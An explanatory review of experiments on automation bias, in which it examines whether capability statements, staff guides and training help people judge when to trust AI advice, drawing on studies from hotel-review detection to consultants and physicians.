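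There was also little evidence for such a general statement. Of the experiments described here, two from Skitka and Mosier's program tested people on flight tasks, and only two small Berlin experiments on exposure to failures had appeared before 2010. The account by Reichenbach and colleagues came out the same year as the review. Manzey was an author of all the Berlin work, so he knew that experiencing failures could help. But the verdict groups "training" with "instructions", and the two did not work equally well. Telling people to check had little effect. Telling them about the bias helped somewhat more, but only with commission errors. Letting them experience a failure had the largest effects, but these were specific to the kind of failure, and none of these studies followed participants for more than a few hours afterward.

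Parasuraman and Manzey explain both automation bias and complacency (too little monitoring of an automated system) mainly through attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In Skitka's simulator, the joystick needed a hand on it all the time while the gauges usually needed nothing, so attention went to the joystick. According to their review, experts are also prone to complacency, and practice alone does not cure it.

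Manzey and colleagues describe how a reliable aid can make people careless. Each correct recommendation raises trust, so the person checks less carefully, and when nothing bad happens, she checks even less carefully. A failure starts a loop in the opposite direction. Their data only partly fit this account. Trust rose and fell as expected, but students did not check noticeably less as correct diagnoses accumulated, and those who had seen 20 in a row made no more errors than those who had seen five. Two hours may have been too short for students to become careless.

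If inattention is the main problem, a written guide doesn't address it. Skitka's students knew that the aid made mistakes, and even overestimated how many, but they were busy. The four students in Berlin who looked without taking in what they saw had followed their instructions exactly. An experiment in which people judge AI answers one at a time, with nothing else to do, leaves out this competition for attention and may make guidance look more effective than it would be for a busy clerk.

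## Experiments on written statements of what an AI can do

The instructions in the simulator experiments were mostly to check an aid's work. Since 2019, several research groups have tested capability statements on people working with modern AI.

These statements differ mainly in how much they cover. An overall statement, such as "80% accurate", describes how often the tool is right across all its work. A case-type statement describes how well the tool does on one kind of case, such as contracts with later amendments.

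An overall statement applies equally to good and bad answers, so the contracts clerk can't use it directly to tell them apart. It can make her accept more answers or fewer. It can help her choose between them only if she compares it with her own confidence, deferring to the chatbot when she is guessing and overruling it when she is nearly certain. This works only if her confidence is accurate. She can use a case-type statement to sort the answers, as long as she recognizes each one's type.

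### One figure for everything

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The reviews came from a public set of 1,600 about Chicago hotels. Half were from TripAdvisor, and half were by writers who had only imagined their stay. Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. The group working alone got 51% right, which is no better than chance. The group that saw an AI's verdict beside each review got 62% right. The group that was also told, truthfully, that the AI was about 87% accurate got 75% right.

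The researchers then showed other groups verdicts from the same AI with a false stated accuracy of 70%, 60% or 50%. Acceptance fell only slightly as the figure fell, and people who read "50%" still followed the AI significantly more often than people who read no figure. Each review had only two possible labels, so an AI with 50% accuracy would have been no better than guessing, and nobody had a reason to follow it. The extra acceptance improved people's results, but only because the AI was much more accurate than stated.

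Adding that the AI "is correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered acceptance by about 10%, to roughly the level of the group with no figure. Lai and Tan conclude that people find it hard to interpret percentages and act on them. Guide writers could easily use counts instead of percentages, but even the clearer version left people no warier of a supposedly useless tool than they would have been with no statement.

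There is only weak evidence that the true figure also helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. People who read "87%" accepted right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones, while people who read no figure did not. But the same difference appeared in a group that saw random words highlighted in each review, and random highlighting can't help anyone tell right from wrong.

Low figures had more effect in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on lie detection. The 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. They guessed who was honest in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers picked the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. About half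 the participants learned the AI's score before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Participants' own first guesses that were right | Switched to the AI, score unknown | Switched to the AI, score known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% of transcripts | 14% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% |

Knowing the score significantly reduced switching to the answers of the two weaker AIs, but not to those of the best one. Participants who did not know the score expected the AI to get about three of the five right, so the score was new information only when it was lower than that. Participants who used the weakest AI without knowing its score ended up with fewer right answers than they started with, and disclosing the score prevented this loss. The best AI improved people's answers whether or not they knew its score.

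An overall figure therefore seems most useful when it corrects a mistaken expectation. Conditions in this experiment were unusually favorable, though, because participants saw the score as both a count and a percentage, and it described the same transcripts they were given. An employer can at best report how a tool did on other people's documents. Even so, participants who knew that the AI had been right only once in five switched to it on 14% of transcripts, although picking a contestant at random would have given them a better chance of being right.

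Participants with the best AI also overestimated their own accuracy. On average, they were about 60% confident in their first guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were right. Someone who believes she is right 60% of the time sees no reason to defer to an AI that is right equally often. To use an AI's overall accuracy figure well, people also need to know how accurate they are themselves, which few staff guides are likely to tell them.

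### Guidelines and practice before the task

A guide can also teach staff to judge the work for themselves. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested this with the same hotel reviews. Its half a dozen rules came from published research, for instance that fake reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as husbands and vacations, while genuine ones are more specific about things like the bathroom and the location. Some participants read the rules, some worked through ten example reviews in which the program highlighted the words that were clues, and some did both. The participants then judged 20 new reviews without AI help.

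Every trained group did better than an untrained group but still got only about 60% right. Only two of the five kinds of training, the rules alone and ten randomly chosen examples, produced a statistically significant improvement. The page of rules, which participants could leave after 30 seconds, worked about as well as any other training.

In a second experiment, all participants first saw the rules and examples. When the AI also highlighted words in each new review, in one color for signs that it was genuine and another for signs that it was fake, their accuracy rose to more than 70%. Adding the AI's verdict, a button to bring up the rules and a statement that the AI was about 86% accurate did not significantly improve accuracy further.

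The training may have had such a small effect partly because people struggled to remember the rules. Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 graduate students think aloud as they worked. Eight of them had read the rules only minutes earlier, and all eight remembered and used a couple. But four students said there were too many to remember, and one found the tutorial helpful but said it was "just hard not being able to reference it".

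People's opinions of the training poorly reflected its effect. About 90% of those who received both rules and examples called the tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but they were no more accurate than the other groups. Employers who ask staff whether an AI guide helped may get similarly positive answers even if it did not improve accuracy.

The rules in this study were about hotel reviews and did not cover the AI's weaknesses. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) showed people those weaknesses directly. Its 234 participants judged ten hotel reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict and highlighted words. Most of them then looked for mistakes in the AI's verdicts and highlighting on eight more reviews, and learned after each one what they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone finished with another ten reviews.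 The AI was right on eight out of ten reviews in both rounds, but participants were not told this.

Among those who did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its verdict 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterward, which suggests under-reliance. They also resisted wrong advice slightly less often, with the rate falling from 64% to 61%, although more caution should have made them better at resisting it.

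He and colleagues suggest that people lost faith in the AI after seeing its weaknesses early on. This is plausible, because the AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of the others. Participants were already underestimating it, guessing that it got about six out of ten right. However, the changes did not differ significantly between the exercise and control groups, so tiredness could explain the decline just as well, since the session took 51 minutes on average.

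Judging hotel reviews is more like judging Dzindolet's camouflage slides than working in the Berlin simulator, because someone who doubts the AI's verdict can check it only by looking again. For such tasks, a list of the AI's typical mistakes may do more harm than good, especially if it omits how rare they are.

### Statements about types of case

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that writes case-type statements automatically. It compares people's past decisions with the AI's answers to find groups of similar cases in which people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did. A language model then describes each group in words, such as "uncongested highways at night". New users learn these rules in a series of short lessons. In each one, they try an example, find out whether they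 and the AI were right, and then read a description of the example's group and advice on whether to use the AI for such cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 online participants in each group. In one task, people looked at blurred photographs taken from cars and said whether there was a traffic light. People and the AI each got around 79% right. People who used the AI without lessons got 77.2%, while those who had taken the lessons got 82.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Those who had taken the lessons also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of the photographs compared with 16.5%. Since the AI was no better than they were, using it more often at random would not have improved their accuracy. Either they had learned when to use it, or the practice had made them better at spotting traffic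 lights.

To check whether practice was the reason, Mozannar and colleagues gave another group examples and feedback but no descriptions. This group got 80.4% right, not significantly better than the group with no lessons. But it was only 2.2 points behind the group with descriptions, and the standard error of that gap is about 1.9 points. The descriptions may have helped, but the experiment was too small to show that they did.

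In the other task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The lessons made no difference here. Participants got 74.4% of the questions right after the lessons and 75.0% without them. The model was far better than the participants, who got 52.8% right alone, so following it was usually the best policy. The model also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer, which sometimes showed that it had no good answer, and this may have been enough to warn people without the lessons.

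Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested case-type statements more directly, without any lessons, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and naming birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI's answers, and 25 had the AI's answers and descriptions of where it did badly. Everyone with an AI read beforehand that it was 90% accurate.

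Each person judged 30 cases. Twenty were ordinary, and the simulated AI got 19 of those right. The other ten came from two types that the AI handled badly. It got two out of five right on one type and one out of five on the other. In the group with descriptions, a sentence appeared beside each of these ten cases. For the reviews, the sentence was similar to "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". For the images, it described how often the AI confused the two relevant classes.

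| Task | Types of case with a description | Overall accuracy compared with working alone | Accuracy on the described cases compared with having the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
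| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | Higher | Higher for woodpeckers only |

Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy, in any of the three tasks, between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without. With about 25 people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone in two of the tasks, but that advantage could have come from the AI itself.

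The descriptions clearly helped with only one of the six types of case, the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. People with only the AI's answers did worse, because they trusted it when it mixed the species up. Adding the descriptions undid that harm, which may be because they told people what the likely mistake was and people could check for it by looking at the bird again.

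With the fake reviews, people knew that the AI was probably wrong but apparently did not know how to respond. They could simply have reversed its answers. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's verdict on all ten described reviews would have given seven correct answers. Participants did not do significantly better on these reviews than people without descriptions, which fits Lai and Tan's finding that people struggle to turn a percentage into a decision.

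The satellite images left little room for improvement. People got around 90% of them right on their own, so they could correct the AI's mistakes without any help.

Part of the gain over working alone came from cases that had no description. People with descriptions tended to follow the AI more on the 20 ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right, although the increase was not statistically significant compared with people who had the AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that once people can attribute an AI's errors to a few kinds of case, it seems more reliable everywhere else. Dzindolet's students also relied more on an aid after learning why it made mistakes, but they did so even when the aid was poor.

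Trust ratings did not differ between people with and without descriptions. In the review and bird tasks, people with descriptions became more accurate over time. In the review task, they started out about as accurate as people who had the AI but no description, and did better only with practice. They may have needed time to get used to the description.

### The matching problem

In Cabrera's study, the researchers sorted the cases in advance, and the software showed participants each description when it was relevant. Someone reading a staff guide has to work out which description applies to each case, and this is the recognition step where a clerk can miss a notice period inside a summary.

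The software also gave people information when it showed no sentence. In those cases the AI was right 95% of the time, and people could safely relax. But when a reader of a guide can't think of anything in it that applies, she can't tell whether the case is safe or she has failed to recognize a risky one.

Some types of case are easy to match. Anyone can count exclamation marks. Others are impossible, as a document from Mozannar's study illustrates. Before starting, all of the participants read a short card about the AI, which is probably the closest thing in these experiments to an ordinary capability guide. For the traffic light task, it gave the AI's average accuracy as 78% and people's as 72%, and then broke down the AI's accuracy by type of image:

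| Type of image | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast weather | 75% |

The most useful line is about images with one to four traffic lights, where the AI does worse than the average person. But participants had to decide whether a blurred photograph contained a traffic light at all, so they would have needed to know the answer already to know that the line applied. They could easily apply the lines about daylight and pedestrians, but the AI's performance in those cases was close to its average, so those lines were of little use. A guide for the contracts clerk could have the same problem. The warning that the chatbot gets notice periods wrong "when a later amendment has changed them" is accurate and precise, but she can use it only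 after she has looked for amendments.

Everyone in Mozannar's study read the card, so the study can't isolate the card's effect. On traffic lights, people who had the card and the AI but no lessons did no better than people or the AI did alone, so the card was evidently not enough for people and the AI to work well together. On the exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues think the card may have helped people do at least as well as the AI.

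The card also shows that a real AI's errors don't fall neatly into a few types of case. In Cabrera's simulation, the descriptions covered a third of the cases and seven of the AI's eight errors, so a person who carefully checked only those cases would have caught nearly all the errors. Mozannar's AI was real, and its accuracy ranged only from 62% to 90% across the types on the card. People who follow a guide to a tool like that will have to check many right answers, and will still leave many wrong ones unchecked in the categories labeled safe.

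Mozannar and colleagues also had software display the relevant rule beside each case, with a recommendation to use the AI or ignore it. Among people who had not taken the lessons, this did not significantly improve accuracy. On the traffic lights, accuracy was 81.4% with the recommendations and 77.2% without. On the exam questions, it was 69.8% with them and 75.0% without, and people took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A recommendation to ignore the AI doesn't help much when people can't answer the question themselves.

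Cabrera and colleagues offer three principles for writing descriptions, which would also suit a staff guide. A description should be actionable, so that people know both whether to override the AI and how. It should be simple enough to remember. It should also be significant, meaning that it covers a common or serious problem, because people start to ignore messages when there are too many. These principles conflict, because broad categories are simple but mix the AI's right answers with its wrong ones, while narrow categories separate them better but produce a long list that few people will remember.

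### Disclosing limits to the public

Most participants in these experiments were online workers who earned a few dollars for a short session and whose only stake in the outcome was a small bonus. Four of the studies used the same collection of Chicago hotel reviews. People do barely better than chance on this task and have nothing to check their answers against. None of the experiments tested professionals on work like their own, as trials with consultants and physicians have.

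In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used a broader sample of 418 people, also from an online panel, chosen to match the British population by sex, age and region. Each person looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with an AI's estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. For every picture, participants rated their trust in the AI's prediction and estimated its accuracy.

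The introduction varied between five groups. The first saw no example predictions. The next three saw high-confidence examples, low-confidence examples, and one of each, respectively. The fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same. Ventura and colleagues expected this group's trust to match the AI's performance best.

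The disclosure had little effect. The groups did not differ reliably on a general trust questionnaire. People who had read about the limitation gave different ratings for individual pictures than people who had seen no examples, but how well their ratings matched the AI's performance depended on how the researchers measured that performance. Showing examples of a confident AI rather than an unconfident one made no difference. People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 pictures.

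The set of pictures people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, meaning how closely their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers judged trust against the AI's performance, which also varied between sets of pictures. For the trust ratings themselves, the two were much closer, at 6.4% for the pictures and 5.4% for the introduction.

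Participants made no decisions about the lesions, so the study is about trust and can't show whether the disclosure would have changed anyone's reliance. Participants also couldn't tell which cases the limitation affected, because a person looking at a single picture can't know whether a slightly rotated copy would have received a different score. Each picture had its own reliability score, but every group saw these scores, so the experiment could not test whether scores like these work better than an explanation read in advance.

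## Training trials with consultants and physicians

A 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, comes closer than any described so far to testing a staff guide under working conditions. The participants were employees, the tasks resembled their own work, and the results could affect their bonuses. Shortly beforehand, some of them had half an hour of training, which included a warning that the AI tool was weak at the kind of task they were about to do. The trained employees did no better than colleagues who had the tool without the training, and may have done worse.

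### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report results for 758 consultants, most of them early in their careers. Their term "jagged frontier" describes how AI can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to people. The researchers gave 385 consultants a set of tasks that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did well, and gave the other 373 a task that it did badly. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants in each group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to use it.

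The journal article describes the overview as videos and documents that explained and illustrated effective ways of using the tool. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account, adds that the training took about 30 minutes. Consultants heard about best practices, saw an example of how to apply them, and then tried GPT-4 on the task they had just completed without it. Those about to do the task that GPT-4 did badly also learned about the pitfalls of using it for problem solving. They saw an example of its reasoning going wrong, and the trainers cautioned them against relying heavily on it for such tasks. The overview therefore included a capability statement, mixed with prompting tips and practice.

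The difficult task was a business case about a fictional company with three brands. Consultants had to write a memo telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed sufficient on its own. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong on a first attempt. A consultant could solve it by using her own judgment or by guiding GPT-4 more carefully.

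| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness of the memo (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Both groups that had GPT-4 did significantly worse on this case than the group that did not, although nobody had to accept its answer and most consultants could evidently have solved the case alone. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua told Somers, in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers' productivity*, that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

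Memos written with GPT-4 were also more persuasive, even when they were wrong. The graders, who did not know the right answer, gave wrong memos written with GPT-4 a score of about 7, compared with about 6 for right memos written without it. A manager who judged these memos by how well they were argued would have had trouble spotting the errors.

### How much the overview mattered

The effect of the overview is less certain. The gap of 10.6 percentage points between the two groups with GPT-4 has a p-value of 0.08 to 0.10, depending on which other factors the analysis controls for. If the overview made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in roughly one experiment in ten. A rough 95% confidence interval, based on the size of the groups, runs from 22 points worse with the overview to 1 point better. Candelon and colleagues write that the trained group did "considerably worse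 on average", which is true of the averages but makes the harm sound more certain than it is. The data still make it unlikely that the overview helped much with this case.

That is still a poor result for the warning. GPT-4's first answer was wrong, so even general caution would probably have raised people's scores, but there is no sign that the overview made people more cautious.

Candelon and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that warned participants "did not challenge its output". Sixty percent of the trained group got the right answer, so many of them must have questioned GPT-4's first attempt or solved the case themselves.

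The experiment included only one task of this kind. About 120 consultants in each group worked on the same business case, so the experiment gives a fairly good estimate of how people did on that case but provides little evidence about other cases. Perhaps the prompting tips happened to produce an especially convincing wrong answer about these three brands. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge the single task as a limitation.

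The overview also combined elements that could have worked against each other. Prompting tips and practice encourage people to use a tool, while a caution encourages them to hold back. The caution might have helped on its own but been canceled out by the rest of the training, or it might have had no effect. An employer who puts "how to get the most out of the assistant" and "when not to trust it" in the same guide has the same problem.

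The overview did help with the tasks that GPT-4 did well. Consultants in that half of the experiment had to come up with a new shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Graders gave their work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the overview. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups is small but statistically significant. This overview probably differed from the one for the business case, since BCG tailored the training to the task and mentions the cautions only for that case.

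One reading of the two results is that the overview made people rely on GPT-4 more without improving their judgment of when to rely on it. That would have helped when its output was good and might have hurt when it was bad. But each consultant worked on only one side of the frontier, so the experiment can't show whether any of them could tell the two sides apart.

Advice to treat everything GPT-4 wrote with suspicion would also have had a downside. In the shoe tasks, consultants who changed its drafts more tended to get lower grades. Candelon and colleagues report that each additional 10% of difference from the draft was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned people to edit more or less, but it suggests that many edits made good drafts worse.

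The researchers had to test their tasks on GPT-4 and adjust them several times to place them on the intended sides of the frontier. Anyone writing an accurate capability statement for a staff guide would need to do similar testing on far more tasks.

### Overconfidence and other explanations

Candelon and colleagues wondered whether the training had made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Someone who has learned some prompting techniques and seen how the tool's reasoning fails may feel that she has dealt with the problem, and so check the tool's output less than someone who knows she is a beginner.

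The consultants' time on the case fits this idea. The trained group finished almost five minutes sooner than the untrained group with GPT-4, and the statistical evidence for this difference is stronger than for the difference in correct answers. On the shoe tasks, the trained group was if anything a little slower, so the training didn't speed up work in general. But better prompting could also explain why the trained group finished the case sooner, so the time saved doesn't prove that they were overconfident or checked less.

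The practice session could have had a similar effect without changing people's opinion of their own skill. Consultants tried GPT-4 on a case they had just solved themselves. If its answer looked good, they would have seen it succeed firsthand soon after seeing an example of it failing for someone else. In the Berlin experiments, operators learned more from failures they experienced than from warnings, and experiencing success may affect people just as strongly. Alternatively, consultants who were busy improving their prompts may have paid less attention to the interview notes.

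An experiment could separate these explanations by splitting the overview into its parts. Some consultants would get only the prompting tips and practice, some only the caution, some both, and some an unrelated lesson of the same length. Each would then work on several cases, with GPT-4 right on some and wrong on others, and estimate the chance that each of their answers was correct. If overconfidence is to blame, the groups with prompting practice should raise their estimates by more than their accuracy justifies, and the people whose estimates rise most should check GPT-4's answers least. If those groups make more errors without raising their estimates, something else is responsible. The experiment would also show whether the caution works by itself, which would be the most useful result for guide writers.

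So far the evidence for overconfidence is indirect. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. Confident people may be more likely to learn about AI, so this doesn't show that learning about it made them overconfident.

Dell'Acqua and fellow researcher Katherine Kellogg told Somers that firms should have an introductory phase in which workers find out where the AI does well and badly and get feedback on their own performance. This would be closer to the Berlin training than a short briefing is, though the BCG experiment did not test it.

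### Physicians after 20 hours of training

The consultants had only half an hour of training and might have done better with more. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that ran from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

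Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual reference sources. The researchers gave 22 physicians error-free recommendations and put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other 22. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence given for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1%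 with flawed advice.

Only three of the six cases in the second group had errors, so the average understates the loss in those cases. If the errors did not affect how physicians handled the other three, the loss was about 28 points per flawed case.

Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show what the course achieved, though people often cite results like this as evidence that AI training doesn't work. Without the course, the physicians might have lost 14 points, or 30. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not remove the effect of wrong advice, which is a reason to doubt that a two-page guide would.

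To measure how much training reduces the harm from flawed advice, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with either error-free or flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered untrained physicians' scores by 25 points and trained physicians' scores by 14, training would have prevented 11 points of that loss. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, does not allow this comparison because all of them had AI training. The same is true of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of on-screen signals.

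It is also unclear whether the result shows automation bias, since wrong information can harm reasoning whether it comes from a chatbot, a colleague or a textbook. The trial compared good and bad advice from the same chatbot, so it can't show that physicians deferred to the chatbot *because* it was automated. A third group that received the same errors as a colleague's opinion could have tested this. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap came from errors lowering scores rather than good advice raising them.

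The distinction matters for choosing how to correct the problem, though not for a patient with the wrong diagnosis. If physicians trust a wrong colleague as readily as a wrong language model, teaching them about the weaknesses of language models addresses only part of the problem, and a habit of checking any second opinion against the evidence might do more good.

### Medical training is not AI training

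*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that "trained" clinicians resisted wrong AI advice much better than trainees did. Their training was medical, and none of the participants had any formal education in AI. The study is therefore about professional expertise and does not provide the comparison that the Pakistani trial lacked.

The 21 participants ranged from medical students to practicing clinicians. Each read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the children they had help from ADIS, software that underlines behavior relevant to autism in clinical notes and suggests a conclusion. These are the numbers of correct decisions with ADIS:

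| | ADIS was right | ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| Medical training not completed | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

The pattern is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it depends on ten decisions about two children for whom ADIS gave wrong advice. If one trainee had decided differently, the pattern would have looked much weaker. The more experienced clinicians may also have dismissed good advice too readily, since they did slightly worse than the trainees when ADIS was right, though the difference was only two decisions.

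Because of a mistake in preparing the records, the notes for one of the two children still contained a sentence stating that the child had autism, while ADIS suggested the opposite. Four of the six people who saw this case with ADIS got it wrong, but so did three of the six who read the same notes without it, so the software may not have caused the errors.

Leroy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should introduce such tools together with AI literacy training. That may be sensible, but nobody in their study had such training, so their results can't show that it would help.

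A larger experiment also found that expertise gives partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

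Workers can learn from a capability guide where to look for errors, but they need expertise to recognize a wrong answer. This suggests that the same guide might help a senior lawyer more than a contracts clerk, although the clerk probably needs the help more.

### Trials with an untrained comparison group

Most trials comparing people with and without AI training involve students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested something very like a written staff guide. They randomly assigned Estonian high school seniors to read either a short description of ChatGPT and its strengths or a longer text. The longer text also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of mistakes, and gave tips on using it well.

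The students then saw eight math puzzles, each with a real answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong but looked trustworthy at first. For each puzzle, students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer or find their own.

| | Short description | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant. By the signal detection formulas, the criterion c rises from about −0.51 to −0.15, so the students who read the full text were more cautious. Their sensitivity, d′, falls from about 0.73 to 0.37, so they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and may have been worse. These are rough estimates from only 36 students, but a test that used only wrong answers would not have shown this pattern.

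The design may exaggerate the harm. When a student declined ChatGPT's recommendation, the researchers removed that answer from her remaining options. A student who declined a correct answer because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself therefore counted as rejecting it, even if she would have reached the same answer on her own. Someone who had just read advice to use ChatGPT carefully might well have declined for this reason.

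Puppart and Aru excluded five students, roughly a fifth of those who received the full text, because they had spent less than 30 seconds on it, but an employer can't exclude staff who skim a guide. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Readers of the full text were slightly, but not significantly, less confident in their answers than the other students. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI training makes people overconfident, at least when the training is mostly reading about limitations.

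Some short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief text reduced overreliance by warning people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru note that such studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

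A longer workshop with practice had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 students aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. Some classes attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and the others had no workshop. In the workshop, students discussed flawed answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later, all the students solved six science problems with a chatbot.

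Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, but nobody told the students this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted complete prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

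The workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. However, Clerc and colleagues calculated a d′ for accepting complete and incomplete prompts of 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that the workshop mainly helped students act on their doubts, for example by rewording a prompt or asking another question. If so, it affected the last step between reading a guide and making a decision.

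This evidence is weaker than it looks. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may already have been better at science. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The study also mostly measured how students handled prompts, which differs from accepting or rejecting an answer. Still, it found a change in behavior two days after the training, whereas the BCG consultants and the Estonian students started the task almost immediately after the lesson.

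### Intentions and behavior

The clearest success among these trials was in what people said they would do. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education to one of three groups. One group saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images on the same topic, and the third saw no educational material. The analysis included 592 participants, who rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT about various health scenarios on a scale up to five.

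For higher-risk scenarios, the average intention was 3.12 without the material, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For lower-risk scenarios, the groups did not differ. People planned to hold back only where the stakes were higher, which is what a good capability guide should achieve, whereas general caution would have lowered both ratings.

But nobody in the trial asked ChatGPT anything. A person may intend not to ask it risky questions but do so late at night, when she is worried and no doctor is available. She also has to recognize which questions are risky, but the experimenters wrote each scenario to be clearly risky or clearly safe. Even if she asks only questions that seem safe, she may get a wrong answer, and the trial did not test what she would do with it.

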